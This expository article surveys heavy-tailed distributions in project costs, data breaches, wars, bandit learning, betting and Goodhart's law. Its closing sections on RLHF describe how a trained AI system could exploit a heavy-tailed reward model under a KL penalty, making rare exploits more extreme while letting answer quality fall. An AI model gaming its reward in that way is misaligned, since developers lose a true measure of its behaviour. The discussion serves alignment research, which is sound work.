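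Solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines had the lowest average overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to the projects' modular design. Builders assemble them from many copies of the same unit, so a problem tends to stay within one unit, and the builders learn from repetition. This is consistent with the explanation that interdependent parts cause IT overruns. For these four kinds of project together, μ was 2.63, so the tail is still heavy but the variance is finite. For the other 19 kinds together, μ was 0.97, which implies an infinite mean.

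The comparison has two weaknesses. First, no accepted measure of modularity exists, so the researchers chose the modular group themselves, and it consists of the four kinds of project at the top of their ranking. Second, a single kind of project makes up most of each group. Pipelines account for 437 of the 612 modular projects, so there is little evidence about the tail for solar or wind farms. IT projects are more than half of the other group, and *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) found that IT was the only one of the 23 kinds with a μ of 1 or less. The estimate of 0.97 is therefore a poor guide to the risk of building a bridge or a railway.

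### Data breaches and other financial losses

A data breach exposes personal records, for example when criminals break into a company's computers or an employee loses a laptop. The number of records exposed ranges from a handful to more than 100 million. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 breaches reported between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law with μ = 0.7 ± 0.1.

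A longer history of breaches includes larger extremes, so at this μ, twice as many breaches typically expose 2.7 times as many records. Data security can therefore seem to be getting worse even when the risk from each breach stays the same.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found a different shape. They tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 US breaches from a later period, 2005 to 2015, and rejected all but the log-normal, which fitted less well above a million records. They found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches. In simulations with no trend, the number of exposed records still rose by at least 282% in about one year out of six.

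The two studies' findings differ less than they seem to. Edwards and colleagues point out that the earlier power law is indistinguishable from the tail of their log-normal. For malicious breaches, their log-normal has a median of 3,141 records and a σ of about 3.3. Its local slope matches that of a power law with a μ of about 0.7 at a million records and 0.85 at ten million. Its mean is finite but, at about 680,000 records, is more than 200 times the median.

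Part of the heavy tail in breach sizes may come from differences between organisations. Maillart and Sornette found that the size of the largest breaches grows faster than the number of employees, and that this growth, combined with the power law in organisation size, can account for the whole exponent of the breach-size distribution. If so, an organisation could foresee much of its risk from its size. But Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between a US university's enrolment and the size of its breaches.

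The number of records is also only a rough measure of harm. Edwards and colleagues estimated cost in two ways, one using a flat $201 per record and the other rising with the number of records to the power of 0.76. Under the second, a μ of 0.7 for records becomes about 0.92 for dollars. The upper end of their projection for three years of US breaches was $179 billion with the flat rate and $20 billion with the second estimate.

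Some later studies measure losses in money. Chen and Wang cite studies from 2019 and 2020 that estimate μ at 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, and a 2024 estimate of 0.65 for detected fraud in firms. They also cite estimates for banks' operational losses, which result from failures such as errors and fraud. Across eight lines of business, these estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six were below 1, but only two significantly so. Chen and Wang were looking for cases where infinite-mean models are useful, so these figures are not typical of financial losses.

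### War deaths

Wars have an even heavier tail, and there are far fewer of them to study. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The largest was the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, the estimated density exponent was 1.53, so μ is about 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. The sample is small, but the estimate is low enough that μ is very probably below 1 over the range of the data.

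A heavy tail makes it hard to judge whether the world has become more peaceful since 1945. Clauset counted a war as large if it was among the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began about every 6 years from 1823 to 1939, but about every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the change, he kept each war's date and repeatedly gave it a size drawn at random from the whole record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as free of large wars as the real one.

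This result doesn't show that the risk stayed the same. By Clauset's calculation, the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance, so the test could easily miss a real halving in the rate of large wars. He acknowledges that the risk may have changed, but argues that a dramatic change is unlikely. If the risk hasn't changed, the chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century is about 43%.

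*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites other studies that do find a change, around 1950 or 1965. Some of them use a wider range of wars. Dividing deaths by world population also nearly always makes wars appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset uses absolute numbers because he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

A μ of 0.53 implies an infinite average number of deaths, but no war can kill more people than are alive. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb deal with this in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) by transforming the death tolls before they fit the tail. If L is the smallest toll in the tail and H is the world population, a toll of y becomes

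z = L − H · ln((H − y) / (H − L)).

When the death toll y is far below the world population H, the transformed toll z is almost equal to y. As y approaches H, z grows without limit. A power law with an infinite mean can therefore describe z, while y always stays below H. Converting the fitted distribution back to actual deaths gives a finite average, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean.

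As with venture returns, the average depends heavily on the assumed maximum. Suppose Clauset's power law holds up to some maximum death toll, and any larger war is counted at that maximum. If the maximum is the death toll of the Second World War, the average war in the tail kills about 570,000 people. If it is 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the average is about 10.5 million, and nearly half of that comes from a 1-in-1,600 chance that such a war kills everyone. No data exist on wars of that size, so the second average is not a forecast.

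### Averages from short records

The average of past losses usually understates the expected loss if the record contains no extreme event. Suppose an action normally costs $10,000 but has a 1-in-200 chance of costing $10 million. The expected cost is about $60,000. After 50 such actions, there is a 78% chance that the $10 million loss has not occurred, in which case the average cost is $10,000, a sixth of the expected cost. If it has occurred once, the average is about $210,000, about 3.5 times the expected cost. These errors cancel out across many agents, but most agents that budgeted from their own average would set aside too little money.

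IT projects may be an example. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found an average overrun of 27% in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects, about a third of the 80% in the larger sample. The mix of projects may have differed, but a gap this large could also arise by chance when the variance is infinite.

Even a record that includes a disaster may be too short to give a reliable average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had data on 19 Olympic Games, including Montreal's, and the average cost was 2.7 times the budget. They could not tell whether a log-normal or a power law fitted better. Their log-normal also implies an average of 2.7, but a Pareto distribution with their estimate of μ, 1.2, implies an average of about 6. With 19 observations, the standard error of μ is nearly 0.3, so μ could be 1 or less, which would make the mean infinite.

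An agent in this position can build a longer record from similar actions by others and use it to estimate the tail instead of relying on the average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends estimating the tail for wars, because the tail exponent is less noisy than the observed mean. The agent can also ask what size of loss it could survive. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that a city should bid for the Olympics only if it could accept a 20% risk that the cost will at least triple.

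## How heavy tails change the value of search and learning

Agents can gain much more from extra attempts when outcomes are heavy-tailed, because the best result improves quickly as attempts accumulate. This is true even if they measure every outcome perfectly. But heavy tails also make it harder to learn which kind of action is best, because the results that matter most are rare.

### The best of many tries

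Suppose an agent makes n independent tries and keeps only the best result. That result is roughly the level that one try in n exceeds, which is the x that solves

n × Pr(X > x) = 1.

*Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) uses essentially this equation to find how fast the maximum grows. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, Pr(X > x) is e^(−x), so x = ln n. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, Pr(X > x) is x^(−μ), so x = n^(1/μ). The tail of a normal distribution falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the best result is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The table gives more exact expected values.

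| Distribution | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Exponential (mean = 1) | 5.2 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Pareto, μ = 3 (minimum = 1) | 6.3 | 29 | 4.6 |
| Pareto, μ = 2 (minimum = 1) | 18 | 177 | 10 |
| Pareto, μ = 1.3 (minimum = 1) | 136 | 4,700 | 35 |

The ratio of 1.5 overstates the benefit of more tries under a normal distribution, because it counts only the gain above the average. If the average option is worth ten standard deviations, a hundred times as many tries raise the expected best by only 11%. For a power law with μ of 1 or less, the expected best is infinite even for a single try.

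A log-normal distribution falls between these cases. With σ = 2, going from 100 to 10,000 tries raises the median best result about 15-fold, and going from 10,000 to a million raises it about 8-fold. With a Pareto distribution at μ = 1.3, each of these increases in tries raises it 35-fold.

The difference is even larger when each try reduces the agent's net result. Suppose each try subtracts a tenth of the average outcome, and the agent decides beforehand how many to make. With an exponential distribution, it should make about 10. With a Pareto distribution at μ = 1.3, it should make about 4,600, but this number falls to about 210 at μ = 1.5 and rises above 200,000 at μ = 1.2. An estimate of 1.3 from a hundred tail observations can't rule out either of those exponents, so it supports searching widely but gives little guidance on when to stop.

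*Extreme bandits*, a 2014 paper by Carpentier and Valko (2026), shows that an agent that keeps only its best result should look for the source with the heaviest tail, not the highest average. Suppose one source gives exponential results with a mean of 10, and another gives Pareto results with μ = 1.3, a minimum of 1 and a mean of 4.3. The expected best result after ten tries is 29 from the first source and 23 from the second, but after a hundred tries it is 52 from the first and 136 from the second. Their algorithm estimates each source's tail exponent and scale, then samples the source with the highest plausible maximum.

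### Limits on the gain from search

An agent's tries are rarely independent. If it tries 100 ideas 100 times each, and every repeat gives the same result, it gets the best of 100 results, not the best of 10,000. Variants of one product, or start-ups that depend on the same technology, are less extreme examples.

The number of options and the size of outcomes are also limited. If no result can be worth more than 1,000 times the minimum, a hundredfold increase in tries at a tail exponent of μ = 1.3 raises the expected best result about tenfold, compared with 35-fold without the cap. Agents may also try their most promising options first, so later tries come from a worse distribution.

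Most importantly, the agent has to be able to use the best result, either by recognising the best option before committing to it or by trying many options and keeping the winner. A company running online experiments can keep the winner, which is why many small tests can beat a few large ones. A venture investor has to pay for the failures too, so making more investments doesn't raise the expected return per dollar.

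How well an agent can pick the best option beforehand depends on how much of the tail it can foresee. If outcomes are log-normal with σ = 2, an agent that could foresee every outcome would typically pick an option worth about 137 times the median from a hundred options. If it could foresee only a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of the outcomes, its choice would typically be worth about 12 times the median.

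### Learning by trial and error

An agent that doesn't know which kind of action pays best has to learn it from results. The usual model is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each of n rounds, the agent chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution. Its regret is what it gives up on average by not choosing the best arm every time:

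regret = n × (mean of the best arm) − expected sum of the means of the chosen arms.

A common strategy is to choose the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the estimated mean plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin is large for arms the agent has tried only a few times, so it doesn't give up on them too early.

With heavy tails, the ordinary average is a poor estimate of the mean. Suppose one arm always returns 1, and another returns 1,000 once in 10,000 tries and otherwise nothing, so its mean is 0.1. If the second arm returns 1,000 on its tenth try, its average jumps to 100. An agent that always picks the arm with the higher average will then choose it about 990 more times before its average falls to 1.

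*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) replaces the ordinary average with estimates that a single extreme reward distorts less. The method assumes that the mean of |X|^(1+ε), where X is the reward, is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, with ε = 1 meaning finite variance. A power law with tail exponent μ between 1 and 2 meets this condition for any 1 + ε below μ.

The truncated mean counts every reward above a limit as zero. For the t-th reward, the limit is

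(u·t / ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)),

where u is an upper bound on the average of |X|^(1+ε), and δ is the chance of error that the agent accepts. With ε = 1, u = 100 and δ = 1%, the limit is about 15 for the tenth reward and 147 for the thousandth. The estimate is too low at first if rewards are positive, but the shortfall disappears as the limit rises.

The median-of-means method splits the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. A single very large reward can therefore distort only one block's average. If five blocks of equal size have averages of 1.1, 0.9, 40.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the estimate is 1.1, whereas the ordinary average of all the rewards is 9.

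Both methods help most when the agent can accept only a small chance of error, as it must over many rounds. If the variance is finite and the agent reduces the accepted chance of error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed margin becomes ten times as wide for the ordinary average but only about 40% wider for the robust estimates.

With these estimates, if the variance is finite, regret grows no faster than it does with bounded rewards, apart from constants. In the worst case, it grows roughly with √n. If the variance is infinite, worst-case regret grows roughly with n^(1/μ), and Bubeck and his co-authors proved that no strategy can do much better. At μ = 1.3, a hundred times as many rounds therefore raise worst-case regret about 35-fold instead of tenfold. The largest single reward grows at the same rate and can determine which arm did better. Nearly equal arms also take much longer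 to tell apart when the variance is infinite, because estimates of the mean converge more slowly.

Researchers have since extended these methods to more complicated problems. In linear bandits, each action has a list of features that determine its average reward. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) argues that researchers misread earlier lower bounds and considered some of these problems solved too soon. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) also allows rewards that an adversary can choose, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies problems in which actions also change the agent's situation.

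### Agents that do not know the tail

The strategies of Bubeck and his co-authors require ε and a bound such as u to set the margin, but past rewards are seldom enough to determine either. An arm that has returned nothing in a hundred tries may be worthless, or it may return 5,000 once in a thousand tries, for a mean of 5. In the second case, there is about a 90% chance that the first hundred tries all return nothing.

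Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, worked out how much this ignorance increases worst-case regret. The table shows their results as exponents, where 0.5 means regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

| What the agent knows about the tail | Finite variance (ε = 1) | Infinite variance (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviness (ε) and scale (u) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
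| Heaviness only | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Over a million rounds, the exponents 0.50, 0.67 and 0.85 give factors of about 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. Their strategy tries every arm a set number of times, estimates the means by median-of-means and then commits to the arm with the highest estimate. The extra regret comes from checking arms that look poor in case they occasionally give a huge reward. An agent that checks less does better on easy problems and worse on hard ones, and Genalti and Metelli proved that no strategy can avoid this trade-off without further assumptions.

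Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, found an assumption that removes most of the cost. Take any rare set of rewards with total probability p, and let b be roughly the amount by which leaving them out lowers the arm's mean. If v is roughly the variance of the remaining rewards, the condition is

b ≤ a√(p·v)

for some constant a. After about 1/p tries, the rare rewards have typically not appeared yet, and √(p·v) is about the standard error of the average. The condition therefore limits the unseen part of the mean to a fixed number of standard errors. Only the best arm has to satisfy it.

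Pareto rewards satisfy a version of the condition unless μ is too close to 1. A rough calculation gives a constant of about 3 at μ = 1.3 and about 20 at μ = 1.05. An arm with Pareto rewards yields moderately large rewards before enormous ones, so its past rewards provide some evidence about the larger ones not yet seen. The arm that yields either nothing or 5,000 provides no such evidence. An agent that learns from many modest successes is therefore in a better position than one waiting for a single huge reward, even if both face the same average, though it still has to know or guess the constant a.

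### Capping extreme rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by making actions that led to high rewards more likely. One enormous reward can change the system's behaviour abruptly, so developers sometimes clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers clip each change in score in Atari games to the range from −1 to 1. The system then learns as much from gaining 10 points as from gaining 1,000.

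Clipping resembles the truncated mean, but its limit usually stays fixed as data accumulate, so the bias never disappears. For Pareto rewards with μ = 1.3 and a minimum of 1, a limit of 10 affects only 5% of rewards but lowers the average reward from 4.3 to 2.7.

Kwa and his co-authors give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip those profits, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Suppose one strategy earns a steady $10,000 a day. Another earns $20,000 on 99% of days and loses $5 million on the rest, so it loses about $30,000 a day on average. If daily gains and losses are clipped at $100,000, the second strategy appears to earn $18,800 a day, and the agent will prefer it. Clipping gains also makes the agent undervalue strategies whose profit comes from a few excellent days.

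Clipping rewards does less harm when their size matters little, as may be true of points in a game. In trading, extreme results may decide whether a strategy makes money, so stabilising training in another way would be safer.

### Expected total or long-run growth

Even an agent that knows every probability has to decide how much risk to take. Suppose it starts with $100 and can bet any share of its money at even odds on a coin that wins 60% of the time. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* uses this bet as an example. The results after twenty such bets are as follows.

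| Share staked each time | Expected final amount | Median final amount |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $219 | $150 |
| 50% | $673 | $51 |
| 100% | $3,834 | $0 |

An agent that maximises its expected total should stake everything on every bet. Its expected total of $3,834 comes entirely from a 1-in-27,000 chance of winning all twenty bets and ending with $105 million. If it loses any bet, it ends with nothing. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) points out that the agent should stake everything even when its advantage is tiny, although this makes ruin almost certain over many bets.

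The alternative is the Kelly rule, which Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived for a gambler with inside information. If the agent stakes a share f each time, its long-run growth rate per bet is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest at f = 0.2. Kelly used logarithms because they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, not because he assumed that money has logarithmic value to the gambler. In an endless game, a gambler who follows the rule will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead.

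In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, Paul Samuelson (2011) accepted that the Kelly gambler would almost certainly end up richer than he would. He argued that this was not a reason to follow the Kelly rule, because it ignores how much an agent gains or loses in the cases where the Kelly gambler does not end up richer. For example, an agent whose utility is −1 divided by its wealth is more averse to losses than the Kelly rule assumes, and would stake only about 10% of its wealth each time, however many bets remained.

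*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) generalises this objection to a standard family of utility functions. Over a long horizon, agents more willing to take risks than the Kelly gambler choose as if they expected an extremely rare run of good luck, while more cautious agents choose as if they expected an extremely rare run of bad luck. Only agents with logarithmic utility plan for the typical run. Rare runs can matter this much even when no single bet has a heavy tail, because returns multiply over repeated bets.

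Supporters of growth-rate maximisation reply that an agent lives through only one history. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) argues that agents who maximise growth will accumulate more resources than others and come to dominate their environment. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) attacks this school, which it reads as telling investors to maximise growth. Even if growth maximisers do end up richest, that doesn't settle what an agent should want.

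The dispute also affects how developers train AI systems, since reinforcement learning usually maximises expected total reward. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a fair coin toss raises the staked money by 50% or lowers it by 40%. Staking everything raises the expected amount by 5% a round, but the most likely amount falls by about 5%. The Kelly stake is 25% of the player's money. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, staked less than everything but still tended to lose money.

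In their other example, a delivery robot earns 90 points per trip on a direct route, with a 1% risk of destruction each time, or 80 points on a safe route. The direct route has the higher average for one trip, about 89 points. But a destroyed robot earns nothing afterwards, so the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. The example therefore doesn't show a conflict between the two goals, because an agent that counts all the future trips it could lose would choose the safe route without the Kelly rule.

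The two goals conflict mainly when winnings compound. Kelly wrote that a gambler who could bet one dollar a week, but not reinvest his winnings, should maximise the expected value of each bet. A company testing many small, separate product changes is in a similar position, while a firm that stakes its whole capital on each project is closer to a gambler who reinvests.

It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose an owner gives $100 each to 100,000 agents, and each agent stakes everything on twenty coin tosses in a row, with a 60% chance of doubling its money on each toss. If every agent bets on separate, independent tosses, the owner spends $10 million and has a 97% chance of at least one winner, worth $105 million. The owner would probably make a large profit even though nearly every agent would be ruined. If all the agents bet on the same tosses, the owner would almost certainly lose the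 whole $10 million.

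## Choosing by a flawed measure when tails are heavy

Searching through many options helps only if the agent can recognise a good result. Usually it sees a score that differs from the true value, and the more options it compares, the more likely it is that at least one score has an unusually large error.

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this form, Goodhart's law doesn't distinguish a measure that becomes less accurate from one that becomes useless or harmful. In the model U = V + X, where U is the score, V the true value and X the error, which of these happens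 depends on the tails of V and X and on how the two are related.

### The optimizer's curse

Picking the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, even if nobody manipulates the measure and every estimate is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The wiki article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With a thousand such options, the average disappointment would be 3.2.

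The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to a good option. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction fixed a simulation error that had distorted some of the original figures, but this conclusion still held. They proposed a form of shrinkage to reduce the disappointment. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a paper published a year after theirs used the same kind of Bayesian analysis.

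Now suppose that value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. An option's true value is then, on average, half its score. The best-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. An agent that could see true values would get 3.2 on average. Searching more widely still helps, since with a million options the average score rises to 6.9 and the average true value to 3.4.

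### Rare but enormous errors

A different kind of error can make a wider search harmful. Suppose true value is again standard normal, and the score equals the true value for 999 options in 1,000. The rest get a false bonus, drawn from a Pareto distribution with μ = 1.5 and a minimum of 100. The agent picks the option with the highest score.

| Options compared | Chance that none has a false bonus | Expected true value of the top scorer | Expected true value with a perfect measure |
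|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | about 0 | 3.9 |

The agent does best with about 140 options. Beyond that, the growing chance of a false bonus outweighs the gain from more choice. With 10,000 options, about ten have false bonuses, and the agent picks the one with the largest bonus. That option's true value is no better than that of an option picked at random.

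Testing the measure beforehand would probably not reveal the problem, because an agent that carefully checked 100 options would have a 90% chance of finding every score exactly right.

If the agent knew that true values followed a standard normal distribution, it could avoid this problem by ignoring every score above 5, since a true value would exceed 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws. Among 10,000 options, the one with the highest remaining score would have an expected true value of 3.9. This works only because true values have a light tail. If a few options were worth hundreds of times as much as the rest, the agent would discard them along with those whose high scores came from error.

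### One large term or two moderate ones

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay by Thomas and Kwa, explains why the tails matter. Suppose value and error are independent and standard normal, and the score, which is the sum of the two, is 8. A value of 4 with an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as a value of 8 with no error, because each extra unit of value or error is rarer than the last. So a high score usually includes some of both.

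With power laws, by contrast, a very high score comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If both follow a Pareto distribution with μ = 2 and a minimum of 1, a total of 100 is about 16,000 times as likely to consist of 99 and 1 as of 50 and 50.

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that accepts any option scoring above a threshold t, as t becomes very large. Using such a threshold resembles picking the best of n options, where t is roughly the score that one option in n exceeds. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and V has a finite mean.

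The first theorem is about heavy-tailed error. It requires the tail of V to be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t, and the error to be "subexponential", which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as one error does. Log-normal and power-law errors are subexponential. Under these conditions, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the agent does no worse than if it had chosen at random.

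The second theorem covers errors whose tails fall faster than any exponential, as the normal distribution's do. The expected true value then grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided V has no upper limit. But this growth can be too slow to matter. If value has a standard deviation of 1 and normal error has a standard deviation of 10, value makes up only about 1% of a high score. An option needs a score of 101 for its expected true value to reach 1, and fewer than one option in 10²³ scores that high.

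For power laws, we can work out the result from the fact that one large term explains a large sum. Suppose that for large t,

Pr(V > t) ≈ a·t^(−μ_V) and Pr(X > t) ≈ b·t^(−μ_X),

and that the error has the heavier tail, so μ_V is larger than μ_X. Nearly all scores above t then come from a large error combined with an ordinary value. A small fraction of them, about (a/b)·t^(−(μ_V − μ_X)), come from a large value. In those cases V is at least t and averages t·μ_V/(μ_V − 1). Adding the two groups gives

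expected V ≈ average V + (a/b) · μ_V/(μ_V − 1) · t^(1 − (μ_V − μ_X)).

If the exponents differ by more than 1, the last term shrinks to zero, as the first theorem implies. If they differ by less than 1, the term keeps growing, but more slowly than t, so value makes up a shrinking share of the score. If V has the heavier tail, nearly all high scores come from large values, and most of the measured gain is real. The table shows examples in which the error has μ = 1.5 and both distributions have a minimum of 1.

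| μ of true value | Average V of all options | Expected V if the score is above 100 | Expected V if the score is above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 460 | 56,000 |

Raising the score from 100 to 10,000 takes about 1,000 times as many options. In the second row, this increases the expected true value tenfold, compared with 32-fold for an agent that could see true values. But only about 9% of options with scores above 100 have a large true value, and only about 1% of those with scores above 10,000 do. Most high-scoring options are ordinary ones with huge errors, and the expected value keeps rising only because the rare exceptions are so valuable.

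A high correlation between goal and score gives little protection when an agent selects for very high scores. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law with μ = 2.5 and a standard deviation only 1/256 as large as the goal's. The overall correlation is 0.99999, but it is about −0.4 among roughly the top 0.6% of scores, and under stronger selection the expected goal falls back to its average. When the goal also follows a power law, with μ = 6, the problem starts only under much stronger selection, at about the top one in four million scores. An agent could use such a measure safely for years before a larger search made it fail.

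El-Mhamdi and Hoang also state that value and score become negatively correlated among the top scorers whenever both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail. But the constant in their formula changes sign when the difference between the exponents reaches 1. For smaller differences the correlation is positive, which fits the second row of the table.

### Penalties for leaving a base policy

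AI developers often limit selection pressure with a penalty instead of a threshold. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score may be badly wrong for unusual answers, so they also penalise the language model for moving away from its base policy, the probability it gave each answer before this training.

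The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy P and a base policy Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over all answers x. It is zero if the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. For scale, always giving the best-scoring of 100 answers from the base policy costs at most about 3.6 nats. Training maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

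Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed. For any target average score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To construct one, they take a very high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t for some constant c. Those answers score at least t, so they add at least c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it grew, and for heavy tails this shrinks to zero as t rises.

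Suppose scores under the base policy follow a Pareto distribution with μ = 2 and a minimum of 1, so the average is 2. The new policy scores above t with probability 5/t, which raises the average to about 12.

| Score t | Probability under the base policy | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 | 0.04 |
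| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 200,000 | 0.00007 |

If the scores instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average, raising the average to 12 would require a KL divergence of at least 3.2 nats.

If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, the expected true value under such a policy stays close to that of the base policy. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

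The negative result shows that bad policies with a low penalty exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both become very large, in which case true value could also grow. They worry more about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the expected score is large, the system can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the extra divergence by letting the quality of its answers fall.

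A stricter penalty might prevent this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily than the KL divergence does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of P(x)/Q(x) under the new policy. In the example above, this stays at about 3.3 however high t is, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

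Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the expected score, but only for tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers some heavy tails but not log-normal or power-law ones. For a power law, the construction of Kwa and colleagues suggests that the order of the divergence must be above μ/(μ − 1), or about 4.3 when μ is 1.3. The proof limits only the score, so it doesn't guarantee that any of the remaining gain is true value.

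### When the error depends on the value

The proofs about true value assume that value and error are independent, which is rarely realistic. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that a measure usually works in the situations it was designed for and fails in others. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with many more artificial faces than people. Similarly, an expert who can usually judge research proposals can't reliably judge one written to skillfully manipulate them. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that the independence assumption is false in practice, partly because more ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate.

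An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how fragile the reassuring results are. True value is standard normal, and an option's score is its true value plus an error. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options with a value between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of value and has a light tail. Yet an option with a score above 6 is over a million times as likely to be an ordinary option with a large error as one whose true value is above 6. If every option had this error, the expected true value would be a fifth of the score and would keep rising. Measuring the best options more accurately therefore makes selection worse, because they no longer benefit from lucky errors while ordinary options still do. As the score rises, the expected true value stops growing. It tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues conclude, because the ordinary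 options most likely to reach a very high score are those with values just below 1.

Choosing the option with the highest score can also be much worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the score rises, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. The tail exponent of the error is 4 for the best options and gradually falls towards 3 for the worst. This small difference is enough to make the highest scores come from ever worse options.

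Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two kinds of dependence between value and error. In the first, both are normally distributed and correlated, and value has the larger variance. Expected value then keeps rising with the score. If error had the larger variance, a strong negative correlation could make expected value fall as the score rises. But the measure would then be negatively correlated with value from the start, which an agent could discover from ordinary data.

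In their second case, the true value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error is larger the closer the true value is to zero. Across all options, the error has a power-law tail. If the tail exponent is 2 and the minimum error is 1, options with scores above 100 have an expected true value of 0.0001. As the threshold rises, the expected true value approaches zero, the lowest possible value.

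Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that errors with lighter tails do more harm, because the expected true value falls faster as the threshold rises. This holds when we compare tails at the same score, but a lighter tail also makes that score rarer. If we instead set the threshold at the score that one option in n exceeds, the expected true value above it is about 1/n for every tail exponent. An agent that compares a given number of options would therefore do about equally badly whatever the exponent.

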